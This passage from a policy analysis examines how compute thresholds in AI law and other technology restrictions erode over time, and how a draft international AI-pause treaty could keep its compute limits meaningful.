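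All three laws classify a model by the compute used to train it, so compute that the model uses after release does not count. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each question, have it make many attempts and keep the best, or run thousands of copies on parts of one project without bringing it over the threshold. In Europe, however, the AI Act counts the compute used to generate artificial data when a developer uses that data for training.

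There is a good reason to leave the compute used to run a model out of the threshold. A developer knows its training compute before releasing a model, but it can't know how much compute customers will later use to run it, and SB 53 favours definitions that let companies determine in advance whether they are covered. However, the threshold becomes a poorer guide to risk as developers shift compute from training to use. The EU can compensate for this by designating a model based on its measured capability, but California has no equivalent power.

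### Too many models above the line

The opposite complaint about fixed thresholds is that they will cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They projected that the compute available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

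| | April 2025, estimated | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The laws may cover more or fewer models than these figures suggest. Some developers will release their models only in China, and the AI Act may not apply to image and video generators. On the other hand, the database behind the forecast includes only notable models, so it misses some less prominent ones. Kaplan's disclosure is another reason for caution about the second row. The forecast extends past trends in compute, and if other developers also find that they can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, fewer models will cross that line than Kumar and Manning expected.

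Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls the growing number of models above the threshold "scope creep" and warns that ordinary models will be covered. Reason Foundation worries instead that dangerous models will fall below 10^26. Both can happen at once. Lowering the threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but cover more ordinary ones, and raising it would do the reverse.

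Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, it would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change from 2025 to 2028. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable and would suit a law aimed at the leading developers. But the threshold would rise with each larger training run, so a new model might fall outside the law even if it was as capable as one covered the year before.

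If the forecast is right, there are two reasons to raise the EU's threshold. A regulator with 165 models to supervise may neglect the few that matter, and companies whose models are by then unremarkable would bear the costs of testing and reporting. But the models just above the threshold will also be more capable than those the drafters had in mind. Negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. With a *g* of 3, a training run of that size in late 2026 achieves what 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP would have achieved then. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, the new one would correspond to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, or 270 times the original. That could still be right if there were evidence that models of this kind are safe, which a growing number of models does not provide.

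### When a modified model counts as new

Officials can also change how much a threshold covers by deciding whose compute counts. The AI Act does not specify how heavily a company must modify somebody else's model before it takes on a developer's duties. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company normally becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, and the original posed a systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

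Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute, since fine-tuning usually takes so little. The rule can also produce odd results for very large models. A company could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that took 10^26 to train and stay below the one-third line, while another company that used half as much to train a model from scratch would exceed the Act's main threshold. The original developer keeps its duties but may know little about how others have modified its model. Kumar and Manning warned that their forecast might be too low because it left out modified models, but the one-third rule makes that error much smaller.

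The one-third threshold is defensible. A lower fraction could have imposed the Act's duties on thousands of small firms that adapt models for particular jobs, with little benefit to safety. As with the Fed's first reading of "engaged principally", an agency supplied a number that the legislature had left out. The guidelines set only an indicative criterion, and the Commission can revise them without the procedure it must follow to change the 10^25 threshold. If modifying a model to give it dangerous abilities comes to take less compute, keeping the fraction at a third would weaken the rule through drift, and raising it would do so through conversion.

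### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The EU has amended the AI Act once since passing it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, explains how the Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in mid-2026, changed the calendar. It mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
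|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems listed by use | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those above 10^25 FLOP | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The rules were postponed because the technical standards that companies could follow to comply were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extension to August. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

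This is layering, because the duties stayed in the Act while the amendment added later dates that delay some of them by sixteen months and others by a year. The amendment also tightened the law by adding new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". Raposo objects that the high-risk rules demand too much and that legislators delayed them instead of fixing them.

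The delay is easy to defend, because companies would have struggled to meet duties whose technical details nobody had written down. But the law erodes if each missed deadline leads to another extension. The standards bodies rely partly on experts from the companies that will have to comply, and after 2026 those companies know that unfinished standards can postpone a law. The rules for general-purpose models were less vulnerable to this, because developers can use a code of practice that was ready in 2025. But following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write such a standard.

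### New powers and about 40 people

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can fine a company just for refusing to provide information. The powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Euronews describes the change as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

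The Commission's AI Office exercises these powers, and The New York Times reported in September 2026 that its safety unit had about 40 people. In April 2025 there were roughly 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, less than one per person in a unit that size. With the same staff, Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028 implies about four models per person, and the top of their range implies nearly eight. Old models need less attention than new ones, and many will fall outside the Act, so the burden should be lighter than these ratios suggest. But one investigation of a leading developer could occupy much of the unit, since the company would know far more about its model than the officials and could afford to contest every step.

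A small staff also weakens the safeguards that make the EU's threshold more adaptable than California's. Someone has to notice a capable model below 10^25 before the Commission can designate it, and gather the evidence for changing the threshold. The Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office to such models, which saves the office some searching, but it still has to make the decision. If the office falls behind, it will be under pressure to raise the threshold just to reduce the number of models it oversees. A larger budget would relieve that pressure without exempting any models from the law.

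## What the cases share and where they differ

No rule in the six cases lost all its force while it formally remained in place. The table gives embryo research and the environmental treaties two rows each because the two rules in each case changed in different ways.

| Rule | Route | Mode | Who decided | Visibility | Time taken | Restraint left | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on banks' securities affiliates | New reading of a phrase, then higher numbers | Conversion | Federal Reserve; courts deferred | High | 10 years | Little on joining banks with investment houses | No, repealed in 1999 |
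| US ban on funding embryo research | Narrow reading of "embryo" and "research" | Conversion | Health department, presidents, courts | High | 10 years | No federal money to derive stem cells, but money to study them | Briefly, by a 2010 injunction |
| UK 14-day limit | New technique outside the definition | Drift | Nobody | Mostly to specialists | About 30 years | Full for embryos, none for embryo models | Not in law |
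| Pause on risky virus research | Narrower test; referral by the funder | Conversion, then displacement | NIH, health department, White House | Policies public, most decisions not | 3 years | Disputed | Yes, from 2025 |
| Whaling moratorium | Permits a state grants itself | Conversion | Each government | High | 18 years | Most | Partly, by a court in 2014 |
| Methyl bromide phase-out | Critical-use exemptions | Layering | All parties, after outside review | High | At once, in 2005 | Most, outside quarantine uses | Yes, exemptions shrank |
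| Chip export controls | Chips designed under the limits; generous licences | Drift and conversion | Commerce Department, president | Rules public, licences mostly secret | 3 years | Much less on direct sales | Partly, for remote access |
| Compute thresholds in AI law | Outdated number | Drift | Nobody | Low until a company disclosed its figures | 3 years | The US line misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models | Not yet |

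Much of this weakening happened even though it was public. The Fed published its reasons for each increase, and anyone could look up Japan's catches. The hidden parts were mostly individual decisions, such as which virus studies NIH referred for review, or facts that only companies knew, such as how much compute they had used.

The two AI rules weakened within about three years, much sooner than the rules on banks, embryos and whaling. This was probably because the technology was advancing quickly and, for chips, because one government could loosen the rule alone.

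Hacker expected that a successful conversion or a long drift would make a rule easier to abolish later by weakening its supporters. Only the banking limit clearly fits that pattern. Congress has renewed the embryo funding ban for some thirty years, and the whaling moratorium has lasted about forty. Weakened rules may last this long because people who have found a way around them no longer need them repealed.

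### Testing the prediction about vetoes and discretion

Mahoney and Thelen predict drift where a rule's defenders can block change and officials have wide discretion. If blocking change means being able to stop a new text, the banking limit, the embryo funding ban and the whaling moratorium all fit that description. All three changed by conversion rather than drift, as Hacker's version predicts.

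Mahoney and Thelen's theory can explain this, because it counts the power to stop officials from applying a rule in a new way as part of a veto. By that standard, the restrictions' defenders had weak vetoes. Securities firms could not stop the Fed while courts accepted any reasonable reading of the law, and other governments could only comment on Japan's permits. Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion when vetoes are weak and officials have wide discretion, and it occurred in both cases.

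This answer becomes circular if an analyst infers from the defenders' loss that they had no veto, so the analyst has to rate the veto on evidence from before the change. These cases have such evidence. The Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies in 1984, three years before the Fed's first order, and the whaling convention had left permits to each government since 1946. The cases support Mahoney and Thelen's theory if one measures the veto over a rule's application separately from the veto over its text, but count against it if one measures only the veto over the text, as a reader of their two-by-two table might.

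Strong defenders and wide discretion did not clearly lead to drift in any of the cases. The closest case is the quarantine exemption for methyl bromide, which each state applies for itself and which the parties could narrow only by acting together. But use under the exemption stayed level, so it is hard to say that the restriction weakened.

The clearest examples of drift fit neither version of the theory well, because they did not need a strong veto. Parliament could have defined embryo models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have withdrawn its 2009 opinion on remote computing at any time, but for years neither did. An update requires somebody to notice the problem and put it ahead of other work, and that may not happen even when nobody opposes the change.

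When vetoes are weak and discretion is wide, Mahoney and Thelen predict conversion, while Hacker predicts formal revision. The virus research pause and the chip controls met these conditions and went through both. Officials first used the discretion that the existing wording gave them, and later rewrote the rules.

The theory also links each mode to a kind of actor. Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion to come from "opportunists", who neither defend a rule nor campaign against it but use whatever openings it leaves. That describes the banks that applied to the Fed in 1987 fairly well. Japan looks more like a "subversive", an actor that follows the rules while hoping to replace them, but they associate subversives mainly with layering. Japan also left the treaty, an option that neither version of the theory includes in its table. Unlike a bank subject to a federal statute, a state can withdraw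 from most treaties, so theories built on domestic policy leave out one of the main options open to a party to an international pause.

### How to tell that a rule has drifted

Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, objected that research on gradual change lacked clear indicators for telling drift, conversion and layering apart. They proposed observable signs for several of these processes. Galvin and Hacker draw on that work, among other studies, for a list of features that usually accompany drift:

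- Realistic alternatives exist, and policymakers purposely do not adopt them.
- The rule's effects are sensitive to circumstances.
- The rule does not update itself.
- Opponents are able to block a revision or hinder its implementation.
- Researchers can measure the change, over a reasonable period.

California's compute threshold clearly has the second and third features. The evidence on the first and fourth is mixed. Legislators dropped the attorney general's power to adjust the law's coverage to satisfy opponents, but they did this before the law passed, so it does not show that anyone later blocked a lower threshold. Measurement depends on what companies choose to disclose, and SB 53 is little more than a year old. There is therefore good evidence that the threshold lost reach, but much weaker evidence that anyone deliberately kept it out of date.

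Theorists disagree on whether drift has to be deliberate. Hacker and colleagues wrote in 2015 of rules "deliberately held in place" while their context shifts, whereas Galvin and Hacker accept that drift can happen without active blocking. *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies* treats drift as an unintended change in a rule's consequences, and separates this from whether anyone recognised the change and how they responded. This distinction fits remote access to chips well. For years after 2009 the gap did little harm, and its persistence can be explained without anyone deliberately keeping it open. By 2026 officials knew about it, and the Commerce Department reportedly delayed action, which may have been deliberate obstruction.

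Even unintended drift is difficult to prove. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2016), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, point out that inaction is hard to see, so research on it must meet a high standard. They ask researchers to compare outcomes, follow reforms meant to correct the drift, and pay attention to the period being studied.

The choice of period matters for other modes too. The whaling catch fell steeply after 1986, nearly quadrupled between 1992 and 2005, and was still far below its starting point in 2022. Someone who studied only the middle period would conclude that the moratorium was collapsing. Comparing outcomes also helps with compute thresholds. The same efficient model can fall below California's threshold and above the EU's, so comparing the two separates the effect of where the threshold is set from the effect of better training methods.

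### Can the categories fit any outcome?

Critics of this theory have long complained that its concepts are unclear, that its picture of actors is too static and that it explains little. In *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, van der Heijden and Kuhlmann (2017) analysed the peer-reviewed studies that applied the theory between 2005 and 2015 and found considerable support for these complaints. They also found that scholars trying to repair the theory had weakened it further by stretching its concepts or inventing new ones.

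Nvidia's H20 escaped the 2023 chip controls partly because memory speed became more valuable after BIS wrote them, which is drift. But Nvidia also designed the chip to fit the rule, and an analyst who stressed that choice could call the episode conversion, even though no official had reinterpreted the rule. If some label can be found for every loosening after the event, the labels do not explain why a rule loosened.

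The theorists accept that the modes can overlap, but reply that they require different things of the people who want change. Hacker and colleagues note that drift requires them only to block an update, while conversion requires someone to redirect the rule. Researchers can therefore check for conversion by looking for a decision to adopt a new reading, such as the health department's 1999 legal opinion on stem cells. The 10^26 threshold has aged without any such decision.

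That reply works better for describing past changes than for predicting new ones. Mahoney and Thelen wanted to explain changes as well as classify them, and a useful test would be a prediction that could fail. *Loper Bright* makes one possible, because it gives opponents of a loose reading a better chance in court. If the theory is right about vetoes, American agencies should now loosen fewer old statutes by reinterpreting them, and more of those statutes should go out of date or gather exceptions instead. If reinterpretation stays just as common, the theory is wrong about the effect of such a veto.

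Capoccia (2016), in *When Do Institutions "Bite"?*, argues that theories of this kind describe well how people renegotiate institutions but explain less about how institutions themselves affect political outcomes, including their own reform. Anyone drafting a pause needs to know how much a rule's design can affect its later reform, because careful wording will achieve little if the rule's fate depends almost entirely on who has power. The two treaties suggest that design has some effect, but the cases are too few and too different to show how much.

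### Why these cases cannot show how often rules erode

These cases were chosen because people had already noticed the rules weakening or argued about whether they were. They can show how erosion happens but not how common it is, because restrictions that worked quietly for decades were never considered. Rules that weakened without anyone noticing would also be missing, which biases the selection in the opposite direction.

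Galvin and Hacker chose four policies that had all drifted, which suited their question about how drift affects politics. Two of the four ended in major reform, but we can't estimate from this how often drift leads to reform, just as we can't estimate from six eroded rules how often rules erode. *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies* reports that researchers had not yet studied drift systematically outside the United States, which is another reason to be cautious about applying these findings to treaties.

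Six cases would be too few to estimate what share of technology restrictions erode, even if they were a random sample. If 60% of all restrictions eroded, a random sample of six would consist entirely of eroded ones about one time in twenty (0.6^6 ≈ 0.047). Estimating the true share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take a random sample of close to 100.

A fair sample would start from a list of restrictions as they were adopted, for example every ban or numerical limit on a technology that a chosen set of legislatures and treaty bodies passed between 1970 and 2000. The list would have to include rules that seem to have held, such as the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, and rules that legislators soon repealed, because a study of surviving rules alone would miss them. Researchers would then:

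- take each rule's purpose, and the quantity to measure, from documents written when it was adopted;
- rate the vetoes and the discretion before looking at what happened;
- measure the remaining restraint at fixed intervals, such as five, ten and twenty years;
- record whether the danger turned out larger or smaller than the drafters believed.

The last item would be the hardest to judge, and leaving it out would count every sensible relaxation as a failure.

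### Erosion or learning: the recombinant DNA guidelines

In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that the altered bacteria could spread cancer or new diseases, and in 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded, prohibiting a few kinds of experiment and requiring special laboratories, weakened bacteria or both for most others.

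The exemptions then grew quickly. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted roughly a third of experiments. Later that year, NIH's advisory committee voted to exempt most work with K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which accounted for about four-fifths of recombinant DNA experiments. NIH at first kept minimal requirements for this work, but soon dropped most of them. Within five years the guidelines had almost collapsed, judged only by how many experiments they covered.

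NIH could cite evidence. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn E. coli K-12 into an epidemic germ, because the strain survives poorly in people and lacks much of what a germ needs to spread. NIH scientists also put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria, which did not infect them. Injecting mice with some preparations of the combined DNA did cause infection, but far less readily than the virus itself.

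Critics thought self-interest had driven the change as well as evidence. The historian of science Susan Wright argued that biologists wanted to head off legislation in Congress and keep up with competitors, at a time when companies were beginning to see commercial uses for the technique. In Wright's account, the Falmouth meeting dealt mainly with epidemics and left other hazards unresolved, such as the risk to laboratory workers, but supporters of the research presented the meeting's conclusion as reassurance about the whole field.

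On balance, NIH's decision to loosen its rules looks more like learning than erosion, although the critics were right about the motives. Many biologists, who stood to benefit, had wanted looser rules before the mouse results arrived, and NIH was both funding the research and testing its safety. But the tests addressed the feared mechanism directly and could have come out badly, and other laboratories could repeat them. The broadest exemption also went to the organism that researchers had studied most, while riskier work, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins, stayed under control. By comparison, when the Fed raised its limit to 25 per cent, it relied on the good record of affiliates operating under lower limits. In the decades since NIH's decision, nobody has traced an outbreak to the kind of experiment it exempted, though that does not prove the decision was sound when NIH made it.

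### When exposure restores a rule

Galvin and Hacker find that people harmed by drift organise in response. Established groups look for new allies and sources of support, and new groups form around the problems the old rule no longer solves. Because the old rule stays in place and is hard to amend, these groups try to work around it in the courts, agencies or states. Galvin and Hacker regard these workarounds as second-best solutions with complications of their own.

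Some of this appears in the six cases, including those where the rule had not drifted. Securities firms and Australia went to court. After President Trump revoked the federal reporting order for large training runs, California and New York put its 10^26 figure into state law, and those laws have the same weakness. But people who lose from a weakened rule may not want it restored. By 1996 the securities firms that had defended the banking limit in court were asking Congress to reform the whole system.

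Galvin and Hacker also argue that those who benefit from drift may accept reform when the turmoil it causes threatens their own political position, often after a crisis or an election. *Policy drift and its reversal* (2017), a study of prescription drug coverage in the United States, similarly concludes that politicians who had favoured drift reversed it only once keeping it became politically risky and they could limit how far the reversal went. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 fits this pattern. It followed a scandal, allowed case-by-case permission, and set a generous limit on how much computing power Chinese companies could rent.

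Reporting alone often achieved little. Japan reported its catches every year while its permits multiplied. By the end of 2025, the health department had still not acted on GAO's 2023 advice about reviewing virus research. In both cases, the information went to the people who had loosened the rule, or to critics who could not overrule them.

The larger reversals came when someone other than the people administering the restriction could make the decision. The International Court of Justice ordered Japan to revoke its permits. NIH's leaders overrode the staff who had shortened the list of risky virus projects. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule and directed BIS to issue it. The exception is the May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies, in which BIS made the correction itself. That was easy because BIS maintained that the requirement had never lapsed.

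An outdated compute threshold is less likely to be restored because the harm it causes is diffuse. A securities firm knows which customers it has lost to a bank, but nobody can point to the accident that a missing transparency report would have prevented. Until something goes wrong, advocacy groups and a few legislators have to do the organising. California will soon provide a test. The state's first yearly report on its threshold is due within weeks of Anthropic's disclosure, but only the legislature can adopt a new definition.

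## Keeping the limit meaningful during a pause: thresholds and definitions

California's legislature must pass a new law to lower the state's compute threshold. A pause on AI training would need a faster procedure, because every improvement in training methods lets developers build a more capable model within the same limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to provide one. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

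### The draft treaty's numbers

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and separately limits further training of a finished model to 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as further training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those weights, but it could forbid large modifications to them.

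Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because it was below the level at which they expected models trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous, and because it left room for methods to improve. The limit was also slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. If efficiency triples each year, a run at the limit can match DeepSeek-V3 about a year after that model's release in December 2024. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it takes about seven months. Both dates have passed.

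For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to give inspectors access to its code and data and estimate the compute in advance. Both American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the developer used only methods on a list kept by the treaty's technical agency. To make hidden training difficult, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take roughly a week to perform 10^22 FLOP.

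The draft restricts research as well as training, because compute and methods can substitute for each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. They add that one invention can be worth years of ordinary progress, as the transformer was, and that an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose models more capable or helps developers evade monitoring, but not narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Governments would enforce them by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The drafters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

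The Director-General, who heads the technical agency, can change a compute limit immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto on the council.

### How fast the limit would have to fall

To hold the permitted capability constant, the authority would have to divide the limit each year by that year's growth in efficiency. The table starts from a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The sixfold and threefold rates are estimates of recent progress, while the slowest is only an assumption about how much progress might continue if the research restrictions worked fairly well. The figures in brackets show how many H100s could reach the limit in 30 days at 40% of their full speed.

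| Years into the pause | Efficiency grows 6× a year | 3× a year | 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 (975 chips) | 10^24 (975) | 10^24 (975) |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 (163) | 3.3 × 10^23 (325) | 6.7 × 10^23 (650) |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^22 (27) | 1.1 × 10^23 (108) | 4.4 × 10^23 (433) |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^21 (5) | 3.7 × 10^22 (36) | 3.0 × 10^23 (289) |

In the first year, the limit restricts companies that can assemble about a thousand chips. After three years of sixfold growth a year, it restricts anyone with five chips, which would cost about $155,000 at the 2025 price. The ban's threshold would by then be below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, so inspectors would have to monitor runs that the current draft doesn't require them to.

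The size limit for unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, it would reach a single chip after about a year and a half of sixfold annual growth, two and a half years of threefold growth, or nearly seven years at the slowest rate. Scher and colleagues warn that, without research restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

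Each cut to the limit would therefore affect people the pause had not affected before, such as university laboratories and firms that train models for their own business. Many of them would lose by it, even though a smaller run using the newest methods can in principle achieve what a larger one used to. Methods that improve general language models may do little for a model of protein structure or factory equipment, and a small team may not know the newest methods. These developers would have planned around a limit that allowed their work, and they could truthfully say that their work had not become more dangerous. The benefit of each cut would be spread over everyone and hard to see. Pierson found that cuts to social programmes were politically difficult for much the same reason.

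Slowing research makes the cuts smaller, but academics who would never train a large model might object to a government deciding which papers they may write. The drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary.

### Losses that governments could not reverse

A government can lower a number that it has raised, but it can't make people forget a training method. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how far they could reverse each loss. On this account a compute limit works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and while models trained below the limit are harmless. Four developments could end one or both of those conditions:

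| Development | Why the limit loses force | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training spread across many small clusters | Large runs no longer need a monitored facility | With difficulty |
| Continued progress in training methods | Dangerous models fit under the limit | Almost impossible |
| New approaches to AI, or models that gain much more from computing longer on each question | Training compute no longer indicates capability | Almost impossible |
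| Failure of the research restrictions | It leads to the other three | With difficulty |

The ratings are judgements, and Barnett is one of the four people who wrote the draft treaty, so the ratings are not independent support for it. The ratings are still plausible, because the losses rated almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software that people can copy. Barnett gives the same rating to developing a catastrophically dangerous model. Its owner could delete it but could not prove to a rival government that no copy remained. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so controlling its use would be much harder than preventing its training.

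Political problems are easier to repair. Barnett rates the influence of AI companies, a state's refusal to accept inspectors and weak enforcement as reversible. Most of the reversals in the older cases repaired problems of this kind, as when a court ended a whaling programme. But if a pause were loosened for two years and then restored, the models trained and the methods discovered in between would remain. This is a reason to err towards a strict limit when the evidence is unclear, though a limit that is too strict would forgo whatever good the forbidden models would have done.

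The speed of future progress is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates of efficiency growth from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the top of that range, a limit of 10^24 would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^22 within a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Restrictions that depend on interviewing human researchers would work less well if AI systems did much of the research.

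### Panels, schedules and triggers

The 2025 paper on a "pause button", *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, recommends regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limit and giving regulators the power to act on its advice quickly, as the European Commission can. A panel can respond to things that no formula anticipates, such as a new approach to AI. But each revision requires the panel to act, so delay benefits anyone who prefers the existing limit. Many of the people qualified to serve on the panel would work for, or hope to work for, the companies the limit restricts. TEAP faced a similar problem in finding independent experts on fumigation.

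Whoever can lower a limit can usually raise it too. The Federal Reserve used its discretion over the phrase "engaged principally" to raise a limit fivefold. The draft treaty requires both governments to consent to any lasting change, which protects against an increase but also lets either government block a cut. If they disagree, the limit stays the same while the capability it permits rises.

A more surprising weakness is that the text doesn't restrict the Director-General's emergency power to lowering the limit. A government could argue that the treaty's members face a security risk unless they train something larger, for example to defend themselves against a country that has not joined. The increase would lapse after thirty days, but in that time 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would perform about 10^25 FLOP, and the resulting model would still exist afterwards. The drafters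 could easily remove this risk by allowing emergency changes only if they lower the limit.

A fixed schedule would write the cuts into the treaty in advance. Opponents would then have to act to stop the cuts, rather than just block each new one, which is the advantage Galvin and Hacker see in a benefit indexed to inflation. Under the draft's voting rule, either government could prevent the other from suspending the cuts.

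Errors in the schedule compound. Suppose it divides the limit by *s* each year while efficiency grows by a factor of *g*. After *t* years, a run at the limit is equivalent to (*g*/*s*)^*t* times the original limit, measured in compute at the original efficiency. If the drafters assume threefold annual growth and get sixfold, the limit is eight times too loose after three years. If they assume sixfold growth and the research restrictions hold it to 1.5, the limit is 64 times too strict after three years. The second mistake would shut down much harmless work and give opponents a good argument for abandoning the schedule. Governments might also postpone each cut as it approached, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI.

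A third option ties the limit to measured capability. The "pause button" paper suggests running a broad set of tests and adjusting the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. If a model trained with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP matched one that had needed 10^24, for example, the authority would cut the limit to a quarter. This follows actual progress instead of a forecast, but it has three weaknesses:

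- It reacts only after somebody has trained the more efficient model.
- Developers who know that a good result will lower the limit have a reason to hide it.
- A pause leaves only small models to test, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements help large models more, so the tests could understate what the same methods would achieve at the limit.

The draft treaty reduces the second problem, because its inspectors see the code for mid-sized runs and its agency can demand copies of the models. The quality of the tests also matters, and the "pause button" paper calls for a substantial safety margin until the science improves. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert companies' descriptions of dangerous capabilities into common, auditable limits. Their limit for cyberattacks was highly uncertain, and they found too little evidence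 to propose a number for biological weapons. They had more success with AI that automates AI research, using a procedure that measures AI progress, establishes a baseline trend and checks whether a new model breaks it. A pause authority could use the same procedure to detect when its schedule had become too slow.

Of the three, a schedule seems the best default, because it is the only one that keeps working when the parties disagree. It would need a panel to correct its errors, and rules that make it easier to speed up the cuts than to slow them down. But some governments might refuse to join a treaty that tightens automatically, and a pause without the United States or China would achieve little.

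### Deciding what counts as training

The limit also depends on which computations officials count. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by changing the number format. These definitions settle disputes that officials would have to resolve if the limit were stated only in "FLOP".

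The line between training and later modification is harder to draw. The draft's limit for later training is a tenth of its main limit, while the test in the EU's guidelines is whether a modification used a third of the original model's compute. A fixed limit is easier to apply, because inspectors don't need to know how much compute someone else used years earlier. However, it goes out of date in the same way as the main limit, and perhaps faster, since much recent progress has come from the later stages of training. If an authority lowered only the main limit, the limit for later training would still go out of date.

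The draft sets its limits per run, and its definitions don't explain how to add up successive rounds of training on one model. California's law counts later modifications towards a model's total. A treaty should do the same for one developer's work on one model, but a rule for combining runs can be too strict. If every experiment that contributed knowledge to a model counted towards its total, a laboratory doing many small, unrelated experiments might exceed the limit without building anything powerful. Inspectors would need some discretion to distinguish such experiments from a single training effort split into several runs, and that discretion would let them apply the rule more loosely over time.

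A pause might also try to separate research from products, by exempting studies that nobody intends to sell or by restricting research while allowing companies to improve what they already offer. Neither distinction is stable, because a method that makes a product cheaper to train usually also makes a more capable model affordable, and the same experiment can serve both research and product development. The whaling and virus cases showed that exemptions based on purpose are weak, since the person seeking the exemption also describes the purpose.

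The draft mostly avoids that test. Development that exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. The draft also forbids any method in runs above 10^22 FLOP until the agency adds it to a list of approved methods. An out-of-date list would therefore be too strict, unlike British law, which left embryo models unregulated because nobody had thought of them when Parliament defined an embryo. The agency would then receive a steady flow of requests to add methods, each probably reasonable in isolation, and approving them one by one would be layering.

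For smaller runs, the treaty still depends on its general definitions. The drafters worry that a ban confined to machine learning would encourage researchers to look for other approaches, so they define AI by the tasks a system performs. They admit that this definition may be too broad and could seem to cover a spellchecker. An authority would have to interpret it constantly, but with a narrow definition the authority would have no power over new techniques.

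### A limit on loss instead of compute

A compute limit weakens as training becomes more efficient. A limit on what training achieves would not have this problem, at least for the stage of training it measures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, proposed such a limit and included OpenAI's internal measurements to support it.

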